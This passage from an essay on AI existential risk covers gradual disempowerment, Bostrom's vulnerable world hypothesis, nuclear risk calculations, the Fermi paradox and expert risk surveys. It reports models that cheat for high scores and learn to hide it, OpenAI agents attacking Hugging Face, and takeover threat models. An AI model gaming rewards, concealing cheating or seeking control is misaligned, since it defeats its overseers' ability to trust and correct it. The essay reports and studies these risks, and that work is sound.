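Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose their influence over society without any hostile machine or sudden advance in AI. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a separate sequence for this route, in which people hand important decisions to machines, then lose any real influence over those decisions, and finally lose every realistic means of regaining it.

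Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. If machines did the work better, a government could live on taxes from automated companies and would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Something similar may already happen where a government gets most of its money from oil, though political scientists disagree about how strong the effect is. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and still is, so institutions may survive if people build them early enough.

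In another of Critch and Tsimerman's scenarios, this route ends in mass death that nobody intends. Robots gain legal rights, do nearly all the work and outnumber human voters. Covering farmland with solar panels becomes more profitable than growing food. People protest, but they have lost their economic and political power, and within a few years most of them starve. RAND's finding that extinction would have to be deliberate covers only the three threats it studied, which did not include this one.

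The scenario moves very fast, with robots taking over most work in about 2030, much sooner than Lee expects. It also requires people to lose both their votes and their property before they run short of food. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* describes a simpler version, in which people lose their jobs to AI and can no longer afford to live. A government could support them with an income that doesn't depend on work, as pensions already do, but only if people still had enough influence to make it pay.

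*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues assume that AI progress continues without interruption. But improving AI requires chip factories, enormous amounts of electricity and a functioning economy. A collapsing society might become unable to improve its machines, and the process could stall before anyone's loss of influence became permanent.

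The hardest part to establish is again that the outcome would be permanent. Kulveit and colleagues think people could still prevent it, though this would take international coordination, regulation and major social change. People have also won back rights that they had lost for generations, often by refusing to work or fight, but refusing has little effect when nobody needs their labour or military service.

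### Whether survivors would recover

Many people doubt that any of this would be permanent, because societies adapt and have recovered from terrible disasters before. Grey and Segerie cite a 2020 analysis by Luisa Rodriguez for the view that a collapse without recovery is possible but extremely improbable. They classify even the Black Death, which killed about a third of Europe's population, as a recoverable catastrophe.

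The usual reply is that those survivors still knew how to do the work that kept them alive, whereas people who had relied on machines for decades might not. Lee imagines that everyone in the chip industry disappears but leaves the equipment and textbooks behind, and thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. He uses the example to show how hard it would be for machines to replace people, but it applies equally to people who have to replace machines. As machines learn a trade and people forget it, people become more dependent on the machines, which can run with less human help.

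How quickly people could relearn a skill depends on how many still have it. Suppose a city needs 320 engineers to run its waterworks by hand. If 20 remain and each can train one beginner a year, their number doubles every year and the city has enough after four years. If five remain, it takes six years. If none remain, people have to learn from manuals and by trial and error. The city might eventually recover, but without water most residents would have to leave or die long before then.

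The survivors would need food, clean water and shelter, which they could get without restarting a chip factory or even a modern waterworks. Hundreds of millions of people still farm small plots, many of them with simple tools. As long as some communities kept those skills, a breakdown of the machines would probably not end civilisation. The case for irreversible collapse is much stronger if machines have taken over farming everywhere, including in the poorest countries.

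Survival would not guarantee recovery. According to the RAND report, as quoted by The Sociable, a small surviving population could still face a high risk of extinction because it would be "far more vulnerable to the next catastrophe". A drought that a country can now survive by importing grain could wipe out a few thousand people who had only one harvest stored.

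## Whether civilisations tend to destroy themselves with their own technology

Long before anyone tried to build a superintelligence, people feared that their inventions would end civilisation. In November 1945, less than four months after Hiroshima, the philosopher Bertrand Russell warned the House of Lords that nuclear weapons could do so. If civilisations generally destroy themselves with their own technology, AI may be only one of several ways this could happen, and people who made AI safe would still have to survive the others.

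### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones are harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom puts down to luck rather than care. People can't put a ball back once they have drawn it, because they can't un-invent a technology.

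His hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless they sufficiently leave what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This is his description of the present world, and it has three features:

- States can't watch people closely enough to stop almost every individual or small group from doing something highly illegal.
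- The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines "devastation" as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over ten years. Today 15% would be about 1.2 billion people. This share is more than double what the two world wars and the 1918 flu killed combined, but the other 85% might recover. The hypothesis could therefore be true even if no existential catastrophe ever happened. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks the evidence doesn't justify confidence that it is false.

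He describes four types of vulnerability:

- **Type-1:** Mass destruction becomes so easy that the few people who want it can devastate civilisation. Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass.
- **Type-2a:** Powerful actors, usually states, have an incentive to do something devastating. For example, each of two nuclear powers might know that whichever struck first would escape retaliation.
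- **Type-2b:** A great many people each have an incentive to do something slightly harmful, and the harm adds up. Bostrom's example is a version of global warming that raises temperatures by 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C.
- **Type-0:** A technology has a hidden risk, and people devastate civilisation by accident when they discover it. Bostrom's example is a physics experiment that unexpectedly converts the Earth into an exotic form of matter, although physicists think the chance of this is negligible.

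In the first three types, the technology does what its users want and the harm comes from how they choose to use it, whereas in Type-0 the technology itself goes wrong.

Bostrom's definition of Type-0 excludes disasters that better cooperation would have prevented. Suppose the scientists building the first atomic bomb had calculated a 1% chance that it would destroy all life, and needed ten more years to be certain. They would have wanted to wait, but might have gone ahead for fear that Germany would get the bomb first. Bostrom would class the resulting disaster as Type-2a. In a Type-0 case, they would have gone ahead even if every country had been cooperating, because they wrongly believed the benefits outweighed the risks.

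By that test, a company that releases a superintelligence it doesn't trust, because a rival is about to release one, exposes the world to a Type-2a risk. If all the world's governments built one together and tested it as well as anyone could, but it failed because of a flaw nobody had found, that would be a Type-0 risk. A treaty might end the race between the companies, but it wouldn't help anyone find the hidden flaw.

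For Type-1, Bostrom considers constant surveillance. Everyone would wear cameras and microphones, and software would scan for suspicious behaviour. At $140 per person per year, the system would cost less than 1% of world output. It might catch a terrorist, but it wouldn't stop an experiment that everybody believed was safe. It could also help a government stay in power for ever, which would also be permanent disempowerment. Bostrom acknowledges the danger of totalitarianism but thinks the protection might be worth it.

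### Two calculations about nuclear explosions

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb would set fire to the atmosphere. Air is mostly nitrogen, and a bomb might heat it enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei. The energy released would heat the surrounding air, and the reaction might spread across the planet. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) reports that Hans Bethe, the head of theory at Los Alamos, estimated that this was very unlikely. But nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists could not rule it out when they tested the first bomb in July 1945.

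Teller and two colleagues set out the argument in a secret report in 1946, the year after the test. They compared the rate at which fusion would produce energy with the rate at which the hot gas would lose energy as radiation, most of which would escape because air is transparent to it. The reaction can spread only if the gas gains energy faster than it loses it. They called the ratio of loss to production the safety factor. With a factor of 3, for example, the gas would lose three times as much energy as it gained, and the reaction would die out.

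They found that the loss was always greater, although the safety factor shrank at very high temperatures. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their conclusion that "no self-propagating chain of nuclear reactions is likely to be started". They still recommended more work, because the argument was complex and they had little experimental data. Physicists at Oak Ridge built an accelerator in the early 1950s to collect that data, and found that nitrogen fused less readily than Teller's group had assumed. In 1961 the Soviet Union exploded a bomb about 2,500 times as powerful as the first nuclear bomb without setting the air on fire.

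A different calculation proved wrong on 1 March 1954, when the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific in a test named Castle Bravo. According to Bostrom, the scientists had predicted a yield of 6 megatons, with a possible range of 4 to 8. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* gives the prediction as 5 to 6 megatons, and Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives it as 6 to 7. All three sources give the actual yield as 15 megatons, about 1,000 times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

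The usual explanation for the miscalculated yield of the Castle Bravo test is a single mistake about lithium. About 40% of the lithium in the fuel was lithium-6, and the rest was lithium-7. A neutron hitting lithium-6 produces tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily and releases a great deal of energy. The designers assumed that lithium-7 would contribute nothing, but fast neutrons can produce tritium from it too. *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project* (Bates and Chadwick, 2024) describes this kind of explanation as often reported. It may be incomplete, since *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (National Security Archive, 2014) notes that exactly how the scientists miscalculated the yield was still classified.

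The fallout made people on Rongelap Atoll, 110 miles away, seriously ill. It also contaminated the 23 crew of a Japanese fishing boat 14 miles outside the official danger area. One of them died that September of liver disease that the radiation may have made worse. One wrong assumption may have been enough to cause this accident, whereas the accidents Perrow describes happen when several small faults combine.

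The calculation that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere was much less exposed to error than the prediction of Castle Bravo's yield, though Bostrom thinks people were lucky that the physicists were wrong only about the yield. Where Teller's group were unsure, they assumed the worst, for instance by treating every collision between nitrogen nuclei as if it led to fusion, so their conclusion would still hold if the truth was milder. The designers of Castle Bravo wanted a best estimate, and seem to have left out a reaction that made the explosion larger. It is less clear how careful the reasoning about the atmosphere was before the first nuclear test, since Teller's group wrote their report afterwards.

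Even a cautious calculation can contain a mistake, and this matters most when the estimated risk is tiny, as Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg argued in a 2010 paper, *Probing the Improbable*. Suppose a calculation puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, but has a one in 1,000 chance of being badly wrong, in which case the real chance of disaster is 1%. The overall chance is then about 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the calculated figure.

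The makers of a superintelligence would be in a weaker position than Teller's group. The physicists knew what air consists of and which two rates to compare, and they could assume the worst value for every uncertain number. Nobody yet knows which quantities to compare for a machine that has to run the world.

### Whether "sooner or later" is right

Bostrom writes that if the urn contains a black ball and research continues, people will eventually draw it. A common argument extends this to any recurring danger, claiming that if a yearly chance of catastrophe persists for long enough, the catastrophe will happen.

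If the risk is *r*₁ in the first year, *r*₂ in the second and so on, then the chance of surviving *n* years is

(1 − *r*₁) × (1 − *r*₂) × … × (1 − *r*ₙ)

If the risk of catastrophe stays at 1% a year, the chance of surviving a century is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The chance of catastrophe is about 63% over a century and more than 99.99% over 1,000 years. But if the risk starts at 1% and falls by 5% each year, the chance of catastrophe over all future time is only about 18%, nearly all of it in the first century.

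| Yearly risk | Total after 100 years | Total after 1,000 years | Total for all time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1% | 63% | over 99.99% | 100% |
| Starts at 1% and shrinks by 5% a year towards 0.1% | 24% | 69% | 100% |
| Starts at 1% and shrinks by 5% a year towards zero | 18% | 18% | 18% |

A civilisation can therefore face some risk every year and still have a good chance of never destroying itself, provided the risk keeps falling fast enough. In the middle row, the risk falls for decades but never goes below 0.1%, so catastrophe is still certain in the end.

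A catastrophe that is certain "in the end" may still be very far off. If the risk were 1% in the first year, half of 1% in the second, a third of 1% in the third and so on, eventual catastrophe would be mathematically certain, but it would take about 10³⁰ years to become more likely than not, long after the Sun has burned out.

So the dispute is about whether the yearly risk falls. Changes in nuclear technology can lower or raise it. Bostrom writes that by the mid-1960s, missile submarines had made it almost impossible for either superpower to destroy the other's whole arsenal in a surprise attack, which gave both less reason to strike first. A good way to track submarines would undo that. Cheaper biotechnology might also raise the risk every year by giving more people access to dangerous tools. Bostrom recommends trying to slow the most dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones,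 such as systems for detecting disease outbreaks, so that the defences arrive first.

The record so far doesn't settle the matter. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. If the yearly risk had been 5%, the chance of getting through the 81 years since then would be less than 2%, so the average risk was probably lower than 5%. With a yearly risk of 1%, the chance would be 44%, so the record is compatible with a risk that would be alarming over a few centuries. Specialists also disagree about how large the risk was. Bostrom cites one estimate that the superpowers had less than an even chance of avoiding nuclear war, and notes that the political scientists Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller thought the danger was always very low. The record is even weaker evidence about the risk of extinction, because nobody would be left to record an extinction if it had happened.

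The answer affects whether it makes sense to build a superintelligence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a superintelligence has a 20% chance of causing an existential catastrophe as soon as somebody switches it on, but otherwise cuts every other existential risk to a tenth. If those other risks total 1% a year, building it lowers the total risk over the next century from 63% to about 28%. If they total 0.1% a year, building it raises the total risk from about 10% to 21%. People who expect civilisation to destroy itself anyway therefore have a reason to gamble on the machine that others lack, but even they would do better to wait if a few more years of work could make the 20% much smaller.

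### What the history of collapse supports

In *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), the anthropologist Joseph Tainter defined collapse as a rapid and substantial loss of social and political complexity. He argued that societies solve problems by becoming more complex, for example by adding officials, soldiers and irrigation works. The first additions bring large benefits, but later ones take more resources and achieve less. Eventually the society uses so much of its resources to run itself that it has no reserves for a drought or an invasion, and many of its members see little reason to keep it going.

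Rome was one of his main cases. Early conquests paid for themselves with loot, but the empire then had to defend a long frontier using taxes on farming. Emperors debased the currency until, by about 270, the main silver coin contained less than 5% silver. Later emperors expanded the army and bureaucracy further, taxes rose, and some peasants abandoned their land.

Luke Kemp, who studies existential risk at Cambridge, covers more than 400 societies in *Goliath's Curse* (2025) and puts more weight on inequality. He argues that rulers take more and more from everyone else until the society is too brittle to survive a shock. He also argues that ordinary people were often better off after a collapse, and that many grew taller and healthier once they stopped paying Roman taxes. But he thinks a modern collapse would be much worse, because today's states have nuclear weapons and most people can no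 longer feed themselves. He considers self-destruction the most likely outcome, but not inevitable.

Kemp also contributed to a 2023 study, led by Marten Scheffer, of how long hundreds of premodern states lasted. The researchers found that a state's yearly risk of ending rose steeply for about its first two centuries and then levelled off. This is some of the best historical evidence on whether risk falls with time, and for those states it didn't. But many of them ended because a neighbour conquered them, and their people went on farming under new rulers.

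This evidence is a long way from showing that civilisations destroy themselves with their own technology. Bostrom himself can't find a civilisation that was destroyed, rather than transformed, by its own inventions. His clearest examples are of people who suffered from somebody else's, such as the native peoples of the Americas after Europeans learned to cross oceans. He mentions Easter Island as a possible exception, because the islanders are supposed to have cut down their forests and then starved. But a 2024 study of ancient DNA found no sign that the population crashed before Europeans came.

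*Questioning Collapse* (2009), a collection of essays edited by the archaeologists Patricia McAnany and Norman Yoffee, challenges the idea that societies fail and vanish. Classic Maya cities emptied more than 1,000 years ago, for example, but millions of people still speak Mayan languages.

Farming empires are also a poor guide to a global industrial society. Modern societies have science, can move food across the world and rebuild quickly. Germany and Japan were both prosperous within about 20 years of losing many of their cities. But they had outside help, which would not be available to a global society. Tainter similarly thought that a modern country in trouble would be propped up or absorbed by its neighbours, so the next collapse, if it came, would have to be global. There has been no global collapse, so we cannot estimate from history how often one happens.

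### The argument from the silent sky

Some people look for other examples beyond Earth. The Milky Way contains at least 100 billion stars, many of them billions of years older than the Sun. A civilisation whose spacecraft spread at 1% of the speed of light could cross the galaxy in about ten million years. There has been plenty of time for this to happen, but astronomers have found no trace of any other civilisation.

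In *The Great Filter* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson argued that at least one step between lifeless chemicals and a civilisation that spreads across the stars must be extremely hard, since nobody seems to have completed them all. The steps include the first living thing, complex cells, animals with large brains and the stage people are at now. He called whatever makes the step so hard the Great Filter. If people have already passed the hard step, they have been very lucky. If it is still ahead, almost every civilisation that gets this far fails to get much further, and there is little reason to expect ours to be different.

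In a 1978 passage that Nielsen (2023) quotes, the astronomer Carl Sagan described the fear that all civilisations destroy themselves and called such despair "quite premature".

Michael Garrett, a radio astronomer at the University of Manchester, suggested in a 2024 paper that AI is the filter. AI improves much faster than space travel, so a civilisation is likely to build a superintelligence while it still lives on one planet, where a single disaster can destroy it. He proposed that technological civilisations typically last less than 200 years.

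That would explain the silence even if civilisations were common. Suppose a new one appeared somewhere in the galaxy every year and lasted 200 years. There would be only about 200 at any time, and if they were spread evenly, each would be roughly 6,000 light years from the next. By the time a civilisation's signals reached its neighbour, the senders would have been dead for thousands of years. However, Garrett chose 200 years because it was short enough to fit the silence. He did not derive it from evidence about AI, so the silence can't count as strong evidence that AI cuts civilisations short.

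In 2010 Katja Grace, who later co-founded AI Impacts, pointed out another difficulty. A superintelligence that killed its makers to use their planet's energy and materials would probably want more of both. It wouldn't need air or food, so it could spread between the stars more easily than its makers could, and astronomers should be able to see it. A takeover of the kind that Yudkowsky and Soares fear would therefore replace one visible civilisation with another, and couldn't explain why we see none.

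The silence of the sky would fit a technology that destroys both its makers and itself, as in Garrett's description of rival military AI systems that fight until nothing is left. It would also fit a machine that ran its makers' world and then broke down, as in Forster's story, or one that rewrote its goal and stopped acting, as Menezes predicts. If the silence were evidence about AI at all, it would therefore be stronger evidence for machines that lose control of their world than for machines that conquer it. It would also fit a machine that survived but had no goal of expanding.

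But any such explanation has to apply to almost every civilisation. If 10,000 civilisations had reached our stage and 99% of them had destroyed themselves, 100 would have survived, and one that spread would be enough to fill the galaxy.

In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Ord question whether the silence needs explaining. They argue that people expect to see aliens only because they multiply together best guesses for quantities such as how often planets form and how often life begins, and ignore how uncertain those guesses are.

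"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" gives an example in which a civilisation has to get through nine steps. The chance of passing each is between 0 and 20%, with every value in that range equally likely, so the average is 10%. Nine chances of 10% multiply to one in a billion, which gives 100 civilisations in a galaxy of 100 billion stars and makes an empty galaxy look almost impossible. But if a computer repeatedly picks each of the nine chances at random from its range, about 21% of the simulated galaxies are empty. The average is still 100 because a few lucky combinations produce enormous numbers of civilisations, which offset the empty galaxies.

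The real uncertainties are far wider. Estimates of how often life begins on a suitable planet differ by dozens of powers of ten. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord used ranges based on the scientific literature, allowing for the fact that we have detected no other civilisations. They put the chance that we are alone at between 53% and 99.6% for the galaxy, and between 39% and 85% for the whole observable universe.

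Their result removes a reason to think that civilisations are in danger from their own technology, because an empty sky is roughly what one should expect if life hardly ever begins. It doesn't show that civilisations are safe. If a spacecraft found microbes on Mars that had started independently of life on Earth, life would seem to begin easily, and by Hanson's reasoning it would become more likely that the hard step is still ahead of us.

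## How likely a catastrophe is, and who thinks so

Estimates of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe range from almost zero to almost 100%. Much of this disagreement is over the four premises of the argument from imperfect makers. Some people accept all four premises for any superintelligence built with present methods. Others think its makers could find and correct the flaws if they took more time. Sceptics mostly doubt the first premise, that people will build such a machine and let it run much of the world.

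### Near-certain with present methods

Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleagues at MIRI accept all four premises. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* quotes Soares as calling the death of everyone on Earth "the most likely outcome". This prediction applies only to a superintelligence that people build with anything like today's methods and understanding, and MIRI thinks a sufficiently aggressive policy response could still prevent the catastrophe.

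Their case is that engineers may get only one attempt. Engineers usually learn from failures, such as a rocket exploding on the launch pad, and build something better. But nobody can test how a machine behaves with the power to take over the world until it has that power, and its first failure then could be final.

Critics reply that progress may come in small steps. If each machine is only slightly more capable than the last, its makers can learn from a long series of near misses. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that even if the steps are small, one of them must be the first at which a takeover could succeed.

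Heidy Khlaaf, who worked on safety at OpenAI and is now the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist, told Scripps News that scientific claims must be open to disproof. The only direct test of MIRI's prediction would be to build the machine, but people can test some of its premises separately. The incidents of July 2026 fit the prediction that trained systems will do things their makers did not intend, but nobody has yet caught a system trying to take over the world.

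### Substantial but avoidable

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about AI. His estimates of the risk vary. MIRI quotes him as telling the Financial Times that a 10% chance of extinction within 20 years would be reasonable, and as saying in April 2024 that the risk was more than 50%. In September 2026 he told the BBC that a 10% chance, potentially within a decade, did not seem unreasonable, according to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*. Hinton has partly explained the difference by saying that the higher figure is his own impression, which he lowers because other experts are less worried.

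Hinton argues that less intelligent beings hardly ever control more intelligent ones. The exception he gives is a baby, which can control its mother because she cares about it. In 2025 he therefore suggested giving machines something like a maternal instinct, though nobody yet knows how to do that.

In 2023 Yoshua Bengio put the chance of catastrophe at about 20%. He wants to build a machine that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own, and in 2025 he founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop one. Such a machine would have no reason to resist being switched off. But a careless user could turn it into something more dangerous by repeatedly asking which action would best achieve some goal and then taking that action.

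Dario Amodei wrote in September 2026 that an extra year or two before AI reaches "critical levels" could greatly reduce the risk, if companies spent it on improving alignment. Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* reports that in 2023 he saw little sense in slowing down, when models were too weak to act coherently as agents. He now thinks that within six to 12 months, without enough safeguards, AI could direct swarms of agents able to take control of large parts of the internet.

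Paul Christiano helped invent a training method behind ChatGPT and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he compares the chance of an AI takeover to "a coin flip" if people build AI as quickly and easily as they can. He hopes they will be more careful, but still sees a "high risk" of takeover within three years.

Christiano argues that training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them. When trainers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to hide it better. He thinks the Hugging Face attack developed much as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents did not treat people as obstacles or try to take over completely. Those exceptions matter because Thorstad objects that a machine may seek some power without seeking anything close to complete control.

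Both sides object to this middle position. MIRI would say that a year or two won't help much if nobody knows a method that works. Sceptics suspect that warnings from AI companies serve the companies, since large firms can follow strict rules more easily than small rivals can. That is a reason to check the warnings, though it applies less to Hinton, who gave up his job at Google before giving his own warnings.

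### Unlikely, or the wrong thing to fear

Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta, thinks present language models will not lead to superintelligence because they learn mainly from text and understand too little of the physical world. He expects better designs eventually, and expects engineers to make them safe through years of refinement, as they did with jet engines. TVW, a public affairs broadcaster in Washington State, reports that he considers "capture and centralized control of AI" the biggest danger, because AI will shape all the information people receive.

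If LeCun is right about language models, the danger is only delayed. His comparison with jet engines is reassuring only if people can survive AI's early failures, and MIRI denies that they can. His own fear is closer to MIRI's than it looks, since a small group that controlled everyone's information for ever could permanently disempower everybody else.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has spent years documenting the mistakes of language models. In a 2023 essay, *AI Risk ≠ AGI Risk*, he argued that unreliable systems could do great harm without being superintelligent if people connected them to enough important things. He thinks extinction is unlikely. He worries mainly about malfunction and misuse, so proof that language models will never become superintelligent would not reassure him.

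Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, question whether people would give machines control of the world. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing a technology and putting it to use. Factories took about 40 years to gain much from electric motors because owners first had to redesign their buildings and working methods. Hospitals and power companies are even slower to adopt technology that could kill people. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect decades of gradual change, with time for audits, monitoring and other ordinary safeguards. They favour preparing society to withstand many kinds of failure over trying to restrict powerful AI to a few organisations.

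However, an AI company can use a new model in its own laboratories long before any hospital does. OpenAI's agents were able to attack Hugging Face without a hospital or power company having to adopt them first. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that ordinary monitoring would have limited the attack, since OpenAI already had suitable software but had not switched it on. The incident supports their view of which safeguards work, but gives little reason to hope that companies will use those safeguards.

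### Testing the premise about building

MIRI argues that human ability is not an upper limit for AI. The width of the birth canal limited the size of the human brain, for example, whereas developers can sometimes give an AI system ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips. Sceptics rarely deny that a superintelligent machine is possible. The two sides mostly disagree about how soon one could arrive, and whether AI systems that improve AI would make progress accelerate sharply.

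Thorstad argues against an intelligence explosion in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), partly on the grounds that ideas get harder to find. He cites the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

Whether that prevents an explosion depends on two quantities. Suppose each improvement multiplies the speed of research by *s*, and the next improvement takes *h* times as much work. Each improvement then takes *h*/*s* times as long as the one before, so progress accelerates if *s* is larger than *h* and slows down if it is smaller.

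The chip figures give a rough value for *h*. Density doubled about 21 times over the period Bloom and colleagues studied, and 1.15²¹ is about 18 or 19, so each doubling took about 15% more researchers than the last. If the first improvement takes 24 months and *h* is 1.15, the later ones take this long:

| Gain in research speed from each improvement | Second improvement | Fifth | Tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
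| 100% | 14 months | 2.6 months | 5 days |
| 15% | 24 months | 24 months | 24 months |
| 5% | 26 months | 35 months | 54 months |

The growing difficulty of chip research is therefore compatible with an intelligence explosion. Thorstad also needs to show that improvements in hardware bring much smaller gains in intelligence. He points to fields such as chess and weather forecasting, where exponential growth in computing power has brought only steady gains in performance. But a chess rating is a poor guide to how much faster a program could do research, so *s* remains uncertain.

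Thorstad also expects bottlenecks. If a fifth of the time spent on AI research went to waiting for experiments that no machine could shorten, even infinitely fast thinking would make research only five times faster.

Progress in 2026 was fast by the measures Christiano used in his lectures. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports his figures from a Center for AI Safety test made up of jobs that take freelancers about ten hours. AI systems completed about 40% of the jobs acceptably by November, up from fewer than 2% a year earlier. He also said that AI advanced further in mathematics during October than in the previous decade.

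These results count strongly against the idea that language models were about to stop improving. They don't measure *s*, however, because a machine can become much better at freelance work or mathematics without making AI research much faster. Christiano thinks machine learning could follow mathematics, but he accepts that machine learning is messier and depends more on scarce computing power (BetaKit, *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*, 2026). Anthropic's reports that Claude writes most of the company's code and leads a quarter of the company's research are more relevant to *s*, but they don't show how much sooner the work gets done.

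Over two months, Christiano raised his estimate of the chance of sustained acceleration from 50% to about two thirds, based on data he has little confidence in. Infobae also reports his claim that three METR researchers spent weeks examining Anthropic's private data and reached a similar conclusion, but could not publish it. Outsiders therefore can't check some of the most relevant evidence.

Forecasters have erred in both directions. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reports that in late 2024 Elon Musk predicted a machine more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025. That year ended without one. The forecasters in a large 2022 tournament badly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, now expects an intelligence explosion in 2027, judging by the title of a November update cited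 in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026).

The first premise doesn't require an intelligence explosion, since steady progress could also produce a superintelligence. But if Thorstad is right, the makers would have more time to find flaws and practise correcting them. His argument therefore lowers the later probabilities in the chain as well as the first.

### What the surveys found

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. In December 2024 it invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading AI venues the year before, and it analysed 1,580 responses. It published the results in September 2026, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes them. The researchers' median estimate of the chance that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" was 10%. A minority gave much higher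 figures, which raised the mean to 18.3%.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 researchers answered the same question in 2023, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The median then doubled in about a year, while the mean hardly moved. Different people answered each time, and many chose round numbers, so the median could double without a large change of opinion.

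Only about 10% of those invited to the AI Impacts survey in 2024 replied. If worried people were more likely to answer, the results would be too high. Self-selection can matter a lot. At a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience's median answer to a similar question was about 50%. But researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented in the survey, because their employers publish less than they used to.

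Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised an earlier round of the survey and pointed to effective altruism, a movement that has increasingly focused on extinction from AI. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that the answers in the 2023 survey were robust, since three versions of the question gave a median of 5% and a fourth gave 10%. Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues reported that between 38% and 51% of researchers in the same survey, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

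Other answers varied far more. Researchers in 2024 gave an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked instead about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The 56-year gap suggests that many respondents did not have a settled forecast.

A University College London survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers seems to contradict AI Impacts. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, reports that an open question about their concerns produced "a very different story". Only 3% named existential risk as their main concern, according to Portfolio. But a researcher can think extinction has a 10% chance and still worry more about fake videos, which already exist.

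The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament compared specialists with superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. The median AI specialist gave a 3% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The gap hardly narrowed after months of discussion.

In 2025 the institute checked some of the shorter-term predictions. An AI system had just reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance by then, and the specialists 8.6%. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. But people whose short-term predictions were more accurate did not consistently give higher or lower estimates of extinction risk, so the check couldn't show whose long-range estimate was better.

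A later project by the institute found that timing explained much of the disagreement. It brought together sceptics, whose median estimate of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was about 0.1%, and worried experts, whose median was about 20%. Their estimates were closer over 1,000 years, when the sceptics put the chance of extinction or a similarly terrible outcome from AI at 30% and the worried experts put it at 40%.

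For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel between 19 May and 10 June 2026 on the chance that, by 2100, AI will cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance at 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and at 10% if AI can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks by then.

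The panel also considered a much smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave this a higher probability (70%) than the median expert did (62%). Some forecasters expected early disasters to lead to protective laws before a later one could kill a tenth of humanity. This is an argument against the third premise, but it holds only if humanity can recover from the early disasters.

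The panel finished before the July incidents, and AI Impacts collected its answers more than 18 months before them, so the respondents' views may have changed since.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses a lower threshold again. The 272 experts who took part in late 2025 judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030, but a loss of $100 billion was enough to count. The surveys look more contradictory than they are when headlines leave out what each one measured:

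| Respondents and date | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI specialists, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | Median 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no deadline | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| AI experts, late 2025 | Over 1 million deaths or $100 billion lost by 2030, for example | Above 10% for 18 of 24 risks |
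| AI experts, May–June 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | Median 2% with slow progress, 10% with rapid progress |

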